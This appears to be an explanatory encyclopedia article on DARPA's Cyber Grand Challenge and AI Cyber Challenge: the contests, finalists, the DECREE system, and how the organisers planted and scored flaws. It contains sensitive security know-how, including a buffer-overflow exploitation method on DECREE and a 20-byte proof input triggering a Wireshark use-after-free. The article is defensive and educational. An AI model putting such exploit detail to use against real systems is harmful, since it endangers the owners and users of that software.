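# DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge and AI Cyber Challenge

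## The two competitions in outline

The Cyber Grand Challenge and the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) were prize competitions for computer systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the first from 2013 to 2016 and the second from 2023 to 2025. In the 2016 final, seven machines defended programs written only for the contest and attacked their rivals' copies. The seven systems in the 2025 final searched real open-source software for flaws and did not attack each other. They used large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text and code that can write both.

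DARPA calls an entrant in either contest a cyber reasoning system, or CRS. The term appears in the official notice of the first contest, *Announcement of Competition under the America COMPETES Act* (2013), in which DARPA asked for unmanned systems that could reason about new flaws in programs, prove that the flaws exist and devise defences.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a programming mistake that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended. The textbook case is the buffer overflow. This function, in the language C, handles a message that arrives over a network:

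```c
void handle(const char *msg, size_t len) {
    char buf[16];
    if (len < 4 || memcmp(msg, "HDR7", 4) != 0)
        return;               /* not one of our messages */
    memcpy(buf, msg, len);    /* copy the message into buf */
    /* ... act on the contents of buf ... */
}
```

The buffer `buf` has room for 16 bytes. The function checks that the message starts with the characters HDR7, then copies the whole message into `buf`, however long it is. A 40-byte message runs 24 bytes past the end of the buffer and overwrites whatever is stored there. In a program without modern protections, that can include the return address, where the processor continues when the function finishes.

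An exploit is an input that takes advantage of such a mistake. A long message of random bytes will probably just crash the program, but an attacker who puts the right address in the right place can take control of it. A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw. Here one line before the copy is enough:

```c
    if (len > sizeof buf) return;
```

It is easy to write a patch that stops an attack but breaks the program. For example, `if (len > 4) return;` prevents the overflow but also drops every message with any content. Judging automatic patching therefore requires testing whether the program still works, as well as whether the attack fails.

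Two techniques for finding flaws matter in both contests. One is fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer that sent random bytes would do badly on the function above, since four random bytes spell HDR7 about once in 4.3 billion tries (256 to the fourth power). Practical fuzzers start from valid messages when they can, and they keep any input that reaches new code and alter it to make new inputs.

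Symbolic execution treats the input as a set of unknowns. The tool follows the program and records the condition that each branch imposes. An input can overflow `buf` only if the first four bytes are H, D, R and 7 and the length exceeds 16, and a solver immediately turns those conditions into a working message. The method scales poorly because each branch that depends on the input can double the number of paths to follow, so thirty such branches in a row can produce about a billion paths.

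Human experts have long practised these skills in a game called capture the flag. Players take apart software they have never seen, and find and repair its weaknesses on a live network. In the attack-defence form, each team protects its own copies of some programs and attacks the other teams' copies. A typical event gives experts about ten programs and 48 hours (DARPA, 2015). The longest-running annual game takes place at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. LegitBS, which organised that game at the time, described the first DARPA contest as "Capture The Flag for autonomous computers" in *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016).

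### Why DARPA used prizes, and for what

DARPA began offering technology prizes in 2004, under a power granted by Congress, with a race for driverless vehicles across the desert. Defense Media Network's *Jump-starting Innovation* reports that none of the 15 finalists got further than 9 miles along the 142-mile course. Eighteen months later a Stanford team won a second race, and many of the people who later led the development of self-driving cars had competed in the series. DARPA hoped for a similar sequence in computer security. Mike Walker, the programme manager who launched the Cyber Grand Challenge, drew the comparison when DARPA (2013) announced the competition.

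With a prize, unlike a research contract, the sponsor does not have to guess in advance which approach will work. Prizes also attract people who would never apply for a contract. In 2017, DARPA's leadership drew up a list of reasons for using prizes, which Defense Media Network reproduces. Alongside hard problems and new research communities, the list includes public attention that can help with recruiting, inform Congress and enhance the DARPA "brand". The leadership also had a set of questions for testing a proposed contest, including whether there are clear measures of success. Software security has no measure as obvious as the finish line of a desert race, so DARPA had to construct one for each of its two contests.

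The first contest was about speed. In 2013 Walker said that defenders took days to patch a newly discovered flaw, and he wanted to cut that to seconds. The delay before anyone discovers a flaw can be far longer. DARPA's favourite example was Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL. DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) noted that Heartbleed had existed for nearly two and a half years before its discovery in 2014, and had left an estimated half a million secure servers open to theft. Walker said the contest's primary goal was "clear proof of principle that machine-speed, scalable cyber defense is indeed possible".

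The contest was a proof of principle. DARPA warned on its contest website, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, that the first generation of systems would not be able to compete meaningfully with expert analysts or defend working networks, just as the self-driving vehicles in its 2004 race had not been ready for the highway.

By 2023 the aim had moved to software that people use every day. Much of it relies on open-source software, which is code that anyone may read and reuse and that volunteers often maintain. DARPA (2023) cited a Linux Foundation estimate that open-source software forms part of roughly 80% of modern software stacks, in everything from phones and cars to electrical grids and factories. The new contest was meant to produce tools that could secure this code at scale. In DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025), Andrew Carney, who managed the programme in its later stages, said that plenty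 of people were already working on finding vulnerabilities automatically and that the gap was in producing patches.

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a federal agency that funds medical research, joined as a partner in March 2024. It wanted the contest to cover software that hospitals depend on. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up an organisation's data and demand payment, grew by 300% in US health care over a decade, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. ARPA-H committed $20 million to prizes and to moving the technology into use.

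### The Cyber Grand Challenge, 2013–2016

DARPA announced the Cyber Grand Challenge on 22 October 2013, with two tracks for entry. DARPA paid teams on the funded track to build their systems, while anyone with a capable system could enter the open track at their own expense. At the kickoff on 3 June 2014, DARPA released DECREE, the stripped-down operating system on which all the contest software would run. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Announces 1st Group of Teams* (2014) reported 35 teams, seven of them funded. By the time registration closed that year, there were 104 teams.

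Most of them never competed. After two dry runs, 28 teams took part in the qualifying event on 3 June 2015, where their machines had 24 hours to analyse and repair 131 programs. Seven qualified, and each received $750,000 to prepare for the final. Only three of the seven came from the funded track, which is some evidence that an open contest finds people whom a contract would miss.

The final took place on 4 August 2016 in a Las Vegas hotel, just before that year's DEF CON, in front of about 5,000 people. DARPA has given three different figures for its length: "almost 10 hours" in its announcement that evening, "more than eight" in DARPA (2016) the next day, and "nearly twelve" on its programme page, DARPA's *CGC*. The prizes were $2 million, $1 million and $750,000. The winner was also invited to play against humans in the DEF CON game that began the day after the final.

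| 2016 finalist | Machine | Who they were | Prize |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ForAllSecure | Mayhem | Start-up founded by Carnegie Mellon security researchers | $2 million |
| TECHx | Xandra | GrammaTech, a software-analysis company, and the University of Virginia | $1 million |
| Shellphish | Mechanical Phish | Graduate students at the University of California, Santa Barbara | $750,000 |
| DeepRed | Rubeus | Engineers from Raytheon, a defence company | – |
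| CodeJitsu | Galactica | Team affiliated with the University of California, Berkeley | – |
| CSDS | Jima | A professor and a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Idaho | – |
| disekt | Crspy | Four capture-the-flag players from Athens, Georgia | – |

### The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025

DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge on 9 August 2023 at Black Hat, a security conference held in Las Vegas the same week as DEF CON. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to make their AI technology available to competitors, and the Open Source Security Foundation, a project of the Linux Foundation, advised on the challenges. Like the first contest, it had two tracks. In March 2024, seven small businesses, including the New York security company Trail of Bits (2024), each received $1 million to develop a system.

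The original plan was for up to 20 teams in the semifinal and up to five in the final. Published counts of the actual field differ. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give 42 entrants in *SoK*, their study of the contest, with seven reaching the final. UC Santa Barbara also counted 42 in the semifinal, while Trail of Bits (2024) wrote of 39 teams and DARPA (2024) of "nearly 40" systems. The Record's *DARPA awards $14 million to semifinal winners of AI code review competition* reported that more than 90 teams had been cut to 39 before the semifinal, so the figure of 90 describes an earlier stage and does not conflict with the others. The count of 42 is perhaps better than 39, since Zhang and colleagues worked from the organisers' documents and discussed the contest with them. Either way, roughly one in six semifinalists reached the final.

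Teams submitted their systems in July 2024, and DARPA announced the semifinal results at DEF CON that August. Each of the seven finalists won $2 million. To accept the prize and advance to the final, a team had to agree to release its system as open-source software afterwards.

The final was longer than its predecessor. DARPA (2025) planned four rounds, three of them unscored rehearsals. The scored round had begun by 2 July, when Trail of Bits published *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway!* (2025), and the systems worked for about 143 hours, or six days. DARPA announced the result on the DEF CON stage on 8 August 2025, without the live contest that an audience had watched in 2016. First prize was $4 million, second $3 million and third $1.5 million. With the $14 million from the semifinal and the $7 million for small businesses, that comes to $29.5 million, the total DARPA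 had advertised.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 in credits for their language models. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million, up to $200,000 a team, for finalists who later put their technology into critical software.

The finalists, in order of their final score, were:

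| 2025 finalist | System | Who they were | Prize in the final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team Atlanta | Atlantis | Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, KAIST and POSTECH | $4 million |
| Trail of Bits | Buttercup | New York security company | $3 million |
| Theori | RoboDuck | AI researchers and security professionals in the US and South Korea | $1.5 million |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | FuzzingBrain | Academic team | – |
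| Shellphish | Artiphishell | Academic team | – |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | Six universities, led by Northwestern | – |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | Industry team | – |

### Continuity and change

Shellphish is the only team name on both lists of finalists. Trail of Bits also took part in both contests, but although it had DARPA funding for the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2014, it was not among the seven finalists of 2016. Tyler Nighswander, who spoke for Theori on DARPA's podcast, said he had been part of the team that won in 2016. He described the second contest as a massive shift in what he thought possible.

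Zhang and colleagues call AIxCC a "spiritual successor" to the earlier contest, which is about right, because the tasks had changed considerably. A CRS from 2016 would have needed a near-total rewrite to enter in 2025, because it read compiled programs, the machine instructions that a processor runs, whereas the later systems received source code, the text that programmers write. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its own system, describes the first contest as a proof of concept on a contrived computer architecture and the second as aimed at practical impact.

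| | Cyber Grand Challenge | AI Cyber Challenge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the systems analysed | Compiled programs, without source code | Source code in C and Java |
| Where the software came from | Invented for the contest, for DECREE only | Real open-source projects, with flaws planted by the organisers |
| Attacks on rivals | Yes | No |
| Main methods | Program analysis, such as fuzzing and symbolic execution | Program analysis together with large language models |
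| Length of the final | One day, live | About 143 hours, results announced later |
| Sponsors | DARPA | DARPA and ARPA-H, with AI companies giving credits and support |

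## The 2016 targets and the DECREE operating system

For the Cyber Grand Challenge, DARPA needed targets that no entrant had seen and that allowed automatic scoring. Real software was a poor fit because its known flaws were public and it rarely came with a proof for every flaw and a test for every feature. DARPA paid several groups of programmers to write small network services from scratch, each with at least one deliberate flaw. Entrants received only the compiled programs, which DARPA called challenge binaries.

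The public archive of the contest, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus*, holds 250 of these programs. The 2016 final used 82 of them. The qualifier had 131, but five were purely diagnostic and did not count towards the ranking, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016).

### Seven system calls

DECREE is short for DARPA Experimental Cyber Research Evaluation Environment. DARPA built it on top of Linux for 32-bit x86 processors and gave it its own format for executable files. The main difference from Linux lies in the system calls, the requests through which a program asks the operating system for anything outside its own memory. Linux has more than 300 and DECREE has seven:

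| Call | What it does | Ordinary equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `_terminate` | Ends the program | `exit` |
| `transmit` | Sends bytes over a connection | `send` |
| `receive` | Reads bytes from a connection | `recv` |
| `fdwait` | Waits until a connection is ready or a time limit passes | `select` |
| `allocate` | Obtains more memory | `mmap` |
| `deallocate` | Gives memory back | `munmap` |
| `random` | Fills a buffer with pseudo-random bytes | reading `/dev/urandom` |

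A DECREE program cannot open a file, start a thread or share memory with another program. It also cannot handle signals, such as the notice Linux sends a program that has accessed memory it does not own. With one minor exception, DECREE kills any program that receives a signal.

DECREE was stripped down partly to make tests repeatable. Legitimate Business Syndicate (LegitBS) compared a challenge binary to a pure mathematical function: the same starting conditions and inputs should always produce the same outputs, instructions and memory accesses. This meant giving up files. DARPA also declared the instructions that read the processor's clock undefined, and started `random` from the same seed for every team facing the same test. Without such measures, a referee could not tell whether a patched program had failed a test because of the patch or by chance.

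DARPA also wanted the test programs to be incompatible with all other software, so that nobody could use the contest's attacks on computers outside it.

The small system also helped the entrants. A symbolic execution tool follows a program's instructions but not those of the operating system beneath it, so its builders have to model each system call. For DECREE they needed seven models. According to *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), many of the team's members considered DECREE the main reason the contest was possible with the technology of the time.

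### What DECREE left out

DECREE lacked two defences that ordinary systems had by 2016 against the kind of buffer overflow described in the previous section. Ordinary systems refused to execute code on the stack, the region of memory that holds local variables and return addresses, and they moved the stack to a different address each time a program started. According to *CGCABI*, DARPA's technical specification for DECREE, every page of the stack is executable and the stack always starts at 0xbaaaaffc. An attacker who could overflow a buffer could therefore put machine code in the message and overwrite the return address with the buffer's predictable location. On an ordinary Linux system, the same message would usually just crash the program.

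The range of flaws was narrow too. DARPA told challenge authors to concentrate on memory corruption. DECREE had no files to steal and no command shell to exploit, so many common attacks on real servers had no direct counterpart. Authors could restore some of the complexity by splitting a challenge into several programs that communicated over ready-made connections, which allowed flaws in the timing between them.

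DARPA was open about this. In *DARPA*, a Department of Defense news report on the final, Mike Walker described DECREE as a very simple research operating system and the targets as small example services. He said the flaws the machines had found were impressive but not as complex as those in real software.

### What an author had to deliver

DARPA's *Submitting a Challenge Binary*, the brief for challenge authors, begins with the problem of difficulty. Nobody makes progress on a program that is too hard, and one that is too easy measures nothing. DARPA asked for programs ranging from challenging to beyond the state of the art. For the final, authors had to rate each flaw as easy, medium or hard to find, to prove and to fix.

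Each program had to perform a realistic task, such as file transfer or remote login, but could not use a real protocol. Groups could not share code with one another, and within a group only library-like functions could appear in more than one program. As a result, studying one program did not help an entrant with another. Authors had to write in C or C++ and could use almost no hand-written assembly language, which could have made a program artificially obscure.

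Along with the flawed program came a fixed version, at least one proof of vulnerability (PoV) for each flaw, and a generator of functional tests. Both versions came from the same source code, in which the author marked the lines that differed. The function in the previous section would have looked like this:

```c
#ifdef PATCHED_1
    if (len > sizeof buf) return;
#endif
    memcpy(buf, msg, len);
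```

The compiler includes the length check only when it builds the fixed version. According to DARPA's *Building a Challenge Binary*, both versions had to pass every functional test, and each proof had to crash the flawed version and leave the fixed one running. DARPA then ran existing analysis tools on the program and checked it for reused code. With the tests and proofs, a computer could judge an entrant's patch without analyzing how it worked. The fixed version also showed that a good patch was possible.

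For the final, DARPA stopped accepting hand-written functional tests and required generators that could each produce at least a million different ones. Entrants could watch the tests arrive over the network, mixed in with their rivals' attacks, so if the tests had repeated, a machine could have learned to recognise them and block everything else. Each program faced up to 1,050 tests a round for at least 15 rounds, or about 16,000 in all, far fewer than a million. But a machine could send the same attack several times in a round, and if tests never repeated, its rivals could identify the attack by its repetition. DARPA therefore let authors repeat a few tests.

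The generator takes a random walk through the program's features. DARPA's *Understanding Poll Generators* builds one for a sample program that reports whether a word is a palindrome. Each test checks the welcome message, then sends a random palindrome 20% of the time and some other word 80% of the time, and checks the answer. Before each word there is a 10% chance of stopping, so a test sends nine words on average. Authors could hold back the tests of some features until late in the event, so a machine that had "fixed" a program by removing an apparently unused feature might then start failing them.

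In the final, each program's memory held a page of 4,096 random bytes, and making the program leak four adjacent bytes of it was one of the two accepted ways to prove a vulnerability. DARPA encouraged challenge authors to make their programs depend on the page, for instance as a list of passwords or the map of a maze, so that a patch could not simply block access to it.

### One challenge from start to finish

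Ghost_In_The_CGC, a program from the final, is a text adventure that Lok Yan wrote for the Air Force Research Laboratory. In *Challenge Information*, the archive's page on the program, Yan explains that the player guides a man named Bob, who is trapped inside a challenge binary with seven portals, one for each system call. Bob escapes through the `transmit` portal.

The game has two deliberate flaws. One is a buffer overflow, in which the program reads up to 256 bytes where the fixed version reads 128. The other is part of the game's story, in which Bob can report the colours of some lights. These show the contents of memory, with green for 1, white for 0 and black for an address not in use. A player who directs the lights at the secret page can read it bit by bit. Yan's fixed version adds a comparison with that page's address, evidently to stop this.

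Yan also added an obstacle to patching, copied from the anti-cheating software of the games company Blizzard. The program computes a checksum of its own code and data and exits if either has changed. A machine could easily get around the check by removing the call to it, or by reducing the 256 to 128 in an instruction that the check skips.

The game entered the final in round 56 and stayed until round 70. Each round lasted about five minutes. CodeJitsu and TECHx submitted working proofs during its first round, and in round 57 both succeeded against all six rivals. Shellphish had a working proof by round 63 and disekt by round 64. At that point, four machines were each breaking every other machine's copy.

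DeepRed did worse at defence. The archive lists no attacks on its copy in round 59, failed attacks in rounds 60 and 61, none in round 62 and successful ones again in round 63. A program went offline for one round whenever its owner replaced it, so the gaps in rounds 59 and 62 probably mean that DeepRed's machine installed a defence and then withdrew it. The self-check may explain the withdrawal, since a patch that triggered the check would have made the game exit and fail its functional tests.

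### Famous flaws recreated

Some of the programs recreated historical security flaws. MS08-067, the Windows flaw that the Conficker worm exploited, appeared twice before the final. According to Lunge Technology's *Overview of released samples*, one of the first two samples that DARPA gave entrants recreated it and was meant to indicate how hard the contest might get. The other recreation was in the qualifier, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Qualifier Challenge* gives it a story in which mice need computing power and decide to build a botnet. The program requests web-like pages from the entrant and mishandles certain file paths in them, as Windows had.

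The final had six such programs, called rematches. Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* reported the results for two of them. Six of the seven machines patched the flaw behind SQL Slammer, a worm that disabled 75,000 systems in under ten minutes in 2003, and six proved the flaw. Six also patched Heartbleed, but only one proved it. A machine can patch a flaw it hasn't proved, because it can harden a program without knowing where the flaw is.

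The most famous rematch was crackaddr, named after a function in the email server Sendmail that parses addresses containing brackets. The function keeps a pointer that marks how far it may write in its output buffer. Each opening bracket should move the pointer back one place, to reserve room for the closing bracket, and each closing bracket should move it forward one. In one case the programmers forgot to move it back, so every such pair of brackets moves the pointer forward by one. After enough pairs, it points beyond the end of the buffer.

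The security researcher Thomas Dullien, known as Halvar Flake, presented this flaw in 2011 as one that program analysis could not detect. Each character can change the limit or leave it alone, so the number of paths multiplies with the length of the input, and short inputs do not trigger the flaw. Patching is also awkward because, as Cromulence, the contractor that wrote the rematch, notes in *Challenge Information*, a machine could not simply reject long inputs when some of the functional tests used them.

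*DARPA's Machine Challenge Solves CrackAddr Puzzle*, by Kerner, linked the solution to Mayhem, the overall winner. However, the archive shows that Mayhem attacked the program from round 34 to round 47 and failed every time. Only Shellphish's machine succeeded, against four rivals in round 46 and five in round 47, the program's last. By then the program had been in play for more than an hour.

Shellphish's machine probably found the flaw by fuzzing, according to mechanicalnull, a security blogger who later studied the case. If so, the result does not contradict Dullien's argument, because he had not claimed that fuzzers would perform poorly.

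Results from another rematch, a recreation of the Morris worm of 1988, suggest that difficulty for a person was a poor guide to difficulty for a machine. Cromulence imitated three network services of the period and rated all their flaws easy to find, prove and patch, but every proof in the archive's table failed. Most came from CSDS and DeepRed, whose proofs against crackaddr and the Ghost game also all failed, so their failures here reveal little. Mayhem, Xandra and Mechanical Phish never attacked the challenge, which is more telling. Cromulence had foreseen a possible reason: the challenge consisted of four programs, and some of the traffic passed between them without going directly to or from the user.

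### The programs as a benchmark

After the final, DARPA (2016) released all the code the machines had produced. The archive now contains this code, along with the programs' source, fixed versions, proofs and tests, all free for research or for anyone staging a similar event.

Few researchers wanted to work on DECREE, however. Shortly before the final, two interns at Trail of Bits made the programs released by then run on Windows, macOS and Linux, mainly by replacing the seven system calls with native equivalents. GrammaTech, which had helped build Xandra, made a version that also runs on ARM processors. The developers of Frama-C, a tool that analyses C source code, adapted one of the programs as a test case.

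In *Your tool works better than mine?*, Trail of Bits argued for using the programs as a standard benchmark. Earlier test collections consisted largely of snippets of flawed code, whereas these were whole programs, such as games and image processors. The company argued that they also had an advantage over real software with inserted flaws, because it was highly confident that all their bugs were already known. A researcher could then count exactly how many bugs a tool had found and missed.

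The final gave reason to doubt that last claim. *DARPA CGC Recap* (Auto, 2017) reproduces a message from Chris Eagle, one of the challenge authors, which says that the machines proved flaws in 20 of the 82 programs and that in at least five of those they found flaws the authors had not intended. Trail of Bits was writing about the earlier programs, but the same kinds of authors wrote those under similar rules. Anyone who scores a tool against the official list of flaws therefore risks counting a real flaw as a false alarm.

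The blogger mechanicalnull tried a newer fuzzer, AFL++, on Dullien's simplified version of crackaddr. AFL++ broke it in under three minutes on a single processor core. But when the blogger doubled either the size of the buffer or the gap between the limit and the buffer's end, the fuzzer found nothing in 24 hours.

In the contest version, the fuzzer also could not get past the commands that the program expects, such as LISTALL. AFL++ normally detects when an input makes a piece of code run more often, but it counts only in rough steps of one, two, four, eight and so on. The program compares commands one letter at a time in a loop, so AFL++ often did not register one more correct letter as progress. After the blogger extracted the commands from the program and gave them to the fuzzer, one run found nothing in about six hours, while a second found the flaw within about an hour. A single success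 or failure on one of these programs is therefore weak evidence about a tool, and a fair comparison needs many programs and repeated runs.

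## The 2025 targets, real programs with planted flaws

The AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source software. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real program, so the organisers planted known flaws in copies of the projects and scored entrants against those. These prepared copies are called challenge projects. Entrants also got credit for genuine flaws that they could prove.

### Five repositories by hand

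The five targets in the 2024 semifinal were the Linux kernel, the web server nginx, the database SQLite and two Java programs, Jenkins and Apache Tika. Jenkins automates building and testing software, and Tika extracts text from documents. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney counted 59 planted flaws in the five targets.

AIxCC released a sample challenge beforehand that shows how much work each target took. The organisers started from version 6.1.54 of the Linux kernel and put back a flaw in its networking code that had been public since 2021. They wrote tests for the affected function and a harness to feed it inputs. They also made up a change history that mixed the harmful change with harmless ones, and wrote a script that gave every entrant the same interface to the project.

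Most of this work had to be redone for nginx or Jenkins. According to Zhang and colleagues, adapting each repository took so much engineering that the organisers switched to OSS-Fuzz, Google's public fuzzing service, for the final. Google (2024) described fuzzing the ordinary C and Java challenges as straightforward and the kernel as trickier. The competitor lkmidas (2025) recounts that the final dropped the kernel and used only C and Java projects that worked with OSS-Fuzz.

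### What OSS-Fuzz supplied

OSS-Fuzz tests open-source projects for free. By June 2024 it had found more than 11,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,200 projects, and these have since been fixed. Each OSS-Fuzz project has a build script and one or more harnesses in a standard form, which saved the organisers much of the preparation for many targets.

A harness can be very short. This one would test the `handle` function from the first section:

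```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    handle((const char *)data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls this function repeatedly with different bytes. Harnesses for C projects normally use the same function name, so a tool that can run one can run nearly all of them.

The build script can also compile a sanitizer into the program. AddressSanitizer, the usual one for C, surrounds each buffer with forbidden zones and stops the program if it writes into one. Without it, a 17-byte message to `handle` would overwrite one neighbouring byte and might do no visible harm. Java checks the bounds of its buffers itself, so the Java challenges had other kinds of flaw, such as endless loops and files written outside the permitted folder. OSS-Fuzz fuzzes Java programs with Jazzer, which has its own checks.

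For a full scan, an entrant received two archives, one with the project's source code and one with the OSS-Fuzz tools to build and run it. For a delta scan, it also received the change to examine. AIxCC published its own copy of OSS-Fuzz so that teams could practise on public projects, but teams could not tell from its project list which ones the final would use.

Under this arrangement, the scoring could register an error only if a harness could reach it and a sanitizer would report it.

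### The make-up of the final

For the final, the organisers made 48 scored challenge projects from 24 repositories, 14 in C and 10 in Java. Sixteen were full scans, meant to resemble a check before a new release, and 32 were delta scans, meant to resemble the review of a proposed change. Five more projects had no harnesses and were not scored. Carney includes them in his totals of 53 challenges and 28 repositories.

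The organisers chose software that matters to critical infrastructure or health care, and added projects to OSS-Fuzz where necessary. The targets varied enormously in size, as these examples from Zhang and colleagues show:

| Project | Purpose | Language | Lines of code | Harnesses | Scored scans | Known flaws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| libexif | Reads the metadata in photographs | C | 16,000 | 2 | 2 delta | 2 |
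| shadowsocks-libev | Encrypted proxy | C | 19,000 | 1 | 1 full | 5 |
| Commons Compress | Packs and unpacks archives | Java | 76,000 | 16 | 5 delta | 5 |
| nDPI | Identifies types of network traffic | C | 136,000 | 55 | 1 full | 0 |
| curl | Transfers data over networks | C | 240,000 | 17 | 5 delta | 6 |
| Apache POI | Reads Microsoft Office files | Java | 433,000 | 17 | 1 full, 1 delta | 7 |
| systemd | Starts and manages services on Linux | C | 740,000 | 47 | 1 full | 4 |
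| Wireshark | Displays captured network traffic | C | 4,901,000 | 47 | 1 full, 6 delta | 12 |

The scored projects contained 63 known flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. They covered 34 types in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of programming errors. Most were synthetic, but a few were real flaws that the organisers found while preparing the challenges. Carney gives a total of 70, perhaps because his figure includes the unscored projects.

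The flaws were unevenly spread. Wireshark, curl, POI and the Java PDF library PDFBox held 34 of the 63. Even a machine that was good at finding flaws therefore missed almost a fifth of the known ones if it could not handle Wireshark.

The organisers included some scored projects with no known flaws only so that the machines could look for zero-days. Zhang and colleagues count eight such projects, but their data imply at least eleven. Seven were full scans, three of them of medical programs, and the others included a delta scan of curl. In *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wondered whether this challenge with "0 vulnerabilities" was a trick question.

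In a benchmark built from the delta scans, the length of a change would be enough to show whether it has a known flaw. Changes with a known flaw ran from 163 to 1,407 lines, while those without one ran from about 3,200 lines to more than a million.

The organisers also sent out 13 SARIF reports, eight true and five false. Each named a file, a region of code and a type of flaw, and the machines had to determine whether the report was correct. A true report could also help them find a flaw. In AIxCC's *decoration contrast*, for example, the report gave the location of the only planted flaw in the compression program xz.

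The organisers had planted a flaw in an invented protocol inside curl, but one of their false reports was about curl's code for HTTP, the protocol of the web. AIxCC's *Very Normal, Everything Is Fine V3* calls that report "wildly incorrect". Real false alarms are usually harder to dismiss, because they tend to concern code that looks dangerous but has a safeguard elsewhere.

### Why the organisers wrote new flaws

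Language models learn from text that includes published flaws, their fixes and articles about them. If the organisers had reused old flaws, a machine might have succeeded by recalling the answer. The sample kernel challenge had this weakness. Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers avoided it in the final by writing most of the flaws by hand, using past flaws as models. This is probably why they did not put old flaws back into curl, which was another of Stenberg's questions. Someone had told him that reusing old flaws was the general idea.

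One of the new flaws is in an otherwise ordinary change to Commons Compress that adds support for symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. The new code does not stop a link from leading outside the folder where the user is unpacking an archive, so a malicious archive can write files elsewhere on the computer. Tim Allison, who planted the flaw, notes in AIxCC's *Pedestrian Fisherman* that this mistake is quite common in other libraries.

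Writing a flaw from scratch did not guarantee that it was new. In POI, Allison removed two checks that limit the resources the library uses on a certain kind of email attachment. He then discovered that a file in POI's test collection triggered the flaw. He concludes in AIxCC's *Arch Assembly Full* that someone had probably already found it by fuzzing. The same challenge included a real flaw that Allison had found in POI by looking for patterns he knew from other libraries, and he points out that no model could have memorised a report of it.

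Even with new flaws, a subtler form of contamination is possible. The models had presumably been trained on the original source code of projects as popular as curl, and might detect lines that differed from it.

### One flaw from code to crash

Wireshark's full scan had six planted flaws. One is in the code that displays telnet, an old protocol for typing commands on a remote computer. AIxCC's *cold double* describes it as a use-after-free, which means that the program goes on using a piece of memory after giving it back. In simplified form, the code does this:

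```c
/* on receiving a window size */
buffer = malloc(columns * rows);
use_window = 1;

/* on switching to line mode */
free(buffer);                 /* but use_window is still 1 */

/* on receiving text */
if (use_window)
    memcpy(buffer, text, length);
```

Each line is correct by itself. The flaw appears only if the three events happen in this order, because the last line then writes to memory that may already hold something else.

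The way in is a harness called `handler_telnet`, which passes its input to Wireshark's telnet code as if it were captured traffic. The organisers' proof is an input of 20 bytes:

| Bytes (hexadecimal) | Meaning in telnet | Effect in Wireshark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `ff fa 1f 00 50 00 18 ff f0` | The window has 80 columns and 24 rows | Reserves 80 × 24 = 1,920 bytes |
| `ff fa 22 01 01 ff f0` | Switch to line mode | Gives the memory back but leaves the flag on |
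| `61 61 61 61` | The text "aaaa" | Writes four bytes into the memory it gave back |

AddressSanitizer stops the program at the third step. Its report gives the line that wrote the four bytes, the size of the region (1,920 bytes), and the places where Wireshark reserved and released it. That is enough for a referee's computer to confirm the proof, and it is a good starting point for a machine writing a patch. The patch would only need to clear the flag when the program releases the memory. The organisers considered the patch easy but the lifetime of the buffer hard to follow.

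### How realistic the challenges were

These tests were realistic by the standards of academic research. *Direction for Detection* (Ristea, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 87 influential papers on finding vulnerabilities with machine learning. In 86% of them, the task was only to decide whether code was vulnerable, and 63% worked on one function at a time. The AIxCC systems had to search whole repositories and produce an input that proved the flaw existed.

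Stenberg was less impressed. He found the flaws in curl "rather straight forward" and suspected that many tools could now find them, though he had not looked much at the other projects. In one of them, the organisers made curl store the X-Powered-By header, in which a web server names the software it runs:

```c
char *xpoweredby = Curl_copy_header_value(hd);
/* the destination has room for 64 bytes */
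memcpy(data->req.xpoweredby, xpoweredby, strlen(xpoweredby));
```

This is the same mistake as in `handle`. In AIxCC's *Very Normal, Everything Is Fine V4 + XHTTPwned*, the organisers agree that the flaw is easy, but defend it by saying that developers often mix up arguments this way. They also suggest two fixes, neither of which works. One always copies 64 bytes, so a short header makes curl read past the end of the incoming text. The other copies only as many bytes as the destination already holds, which is normally none.

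Other easy flaws tested something besides discovery. According to AIxCC's *Littoral Bonsai*, any fuzzer could find the four in systemd, but at least eight harnesses could trigger one or another of them, and a machine had to work out which crashes had the same cause. The five in shadowsocks-libev are nearly identical one-byte errors in one large function. The organisers explain in AIxCC's *rabbit fix* that they planted them to see whether a machine would patch every one.

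Stenberg also complained of near-duplicates, in which an invented protocol leads curl to use an invalid pointer and crash. He had only partial information from the contest's website. These flaws form a series modelled on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the difficulty lies in reaching the faulty line. In the first version the server has to send one fixed reply, and in the second it has to send four, according to AIxCC's *Very Normal, Everything Is Fine V2*. In the third it has to return the results of several operations that curl performs on its data, such as combining every byte with a fixed number. The last version requires a message encrypted with a given key. No finalist triggered either of the last two.

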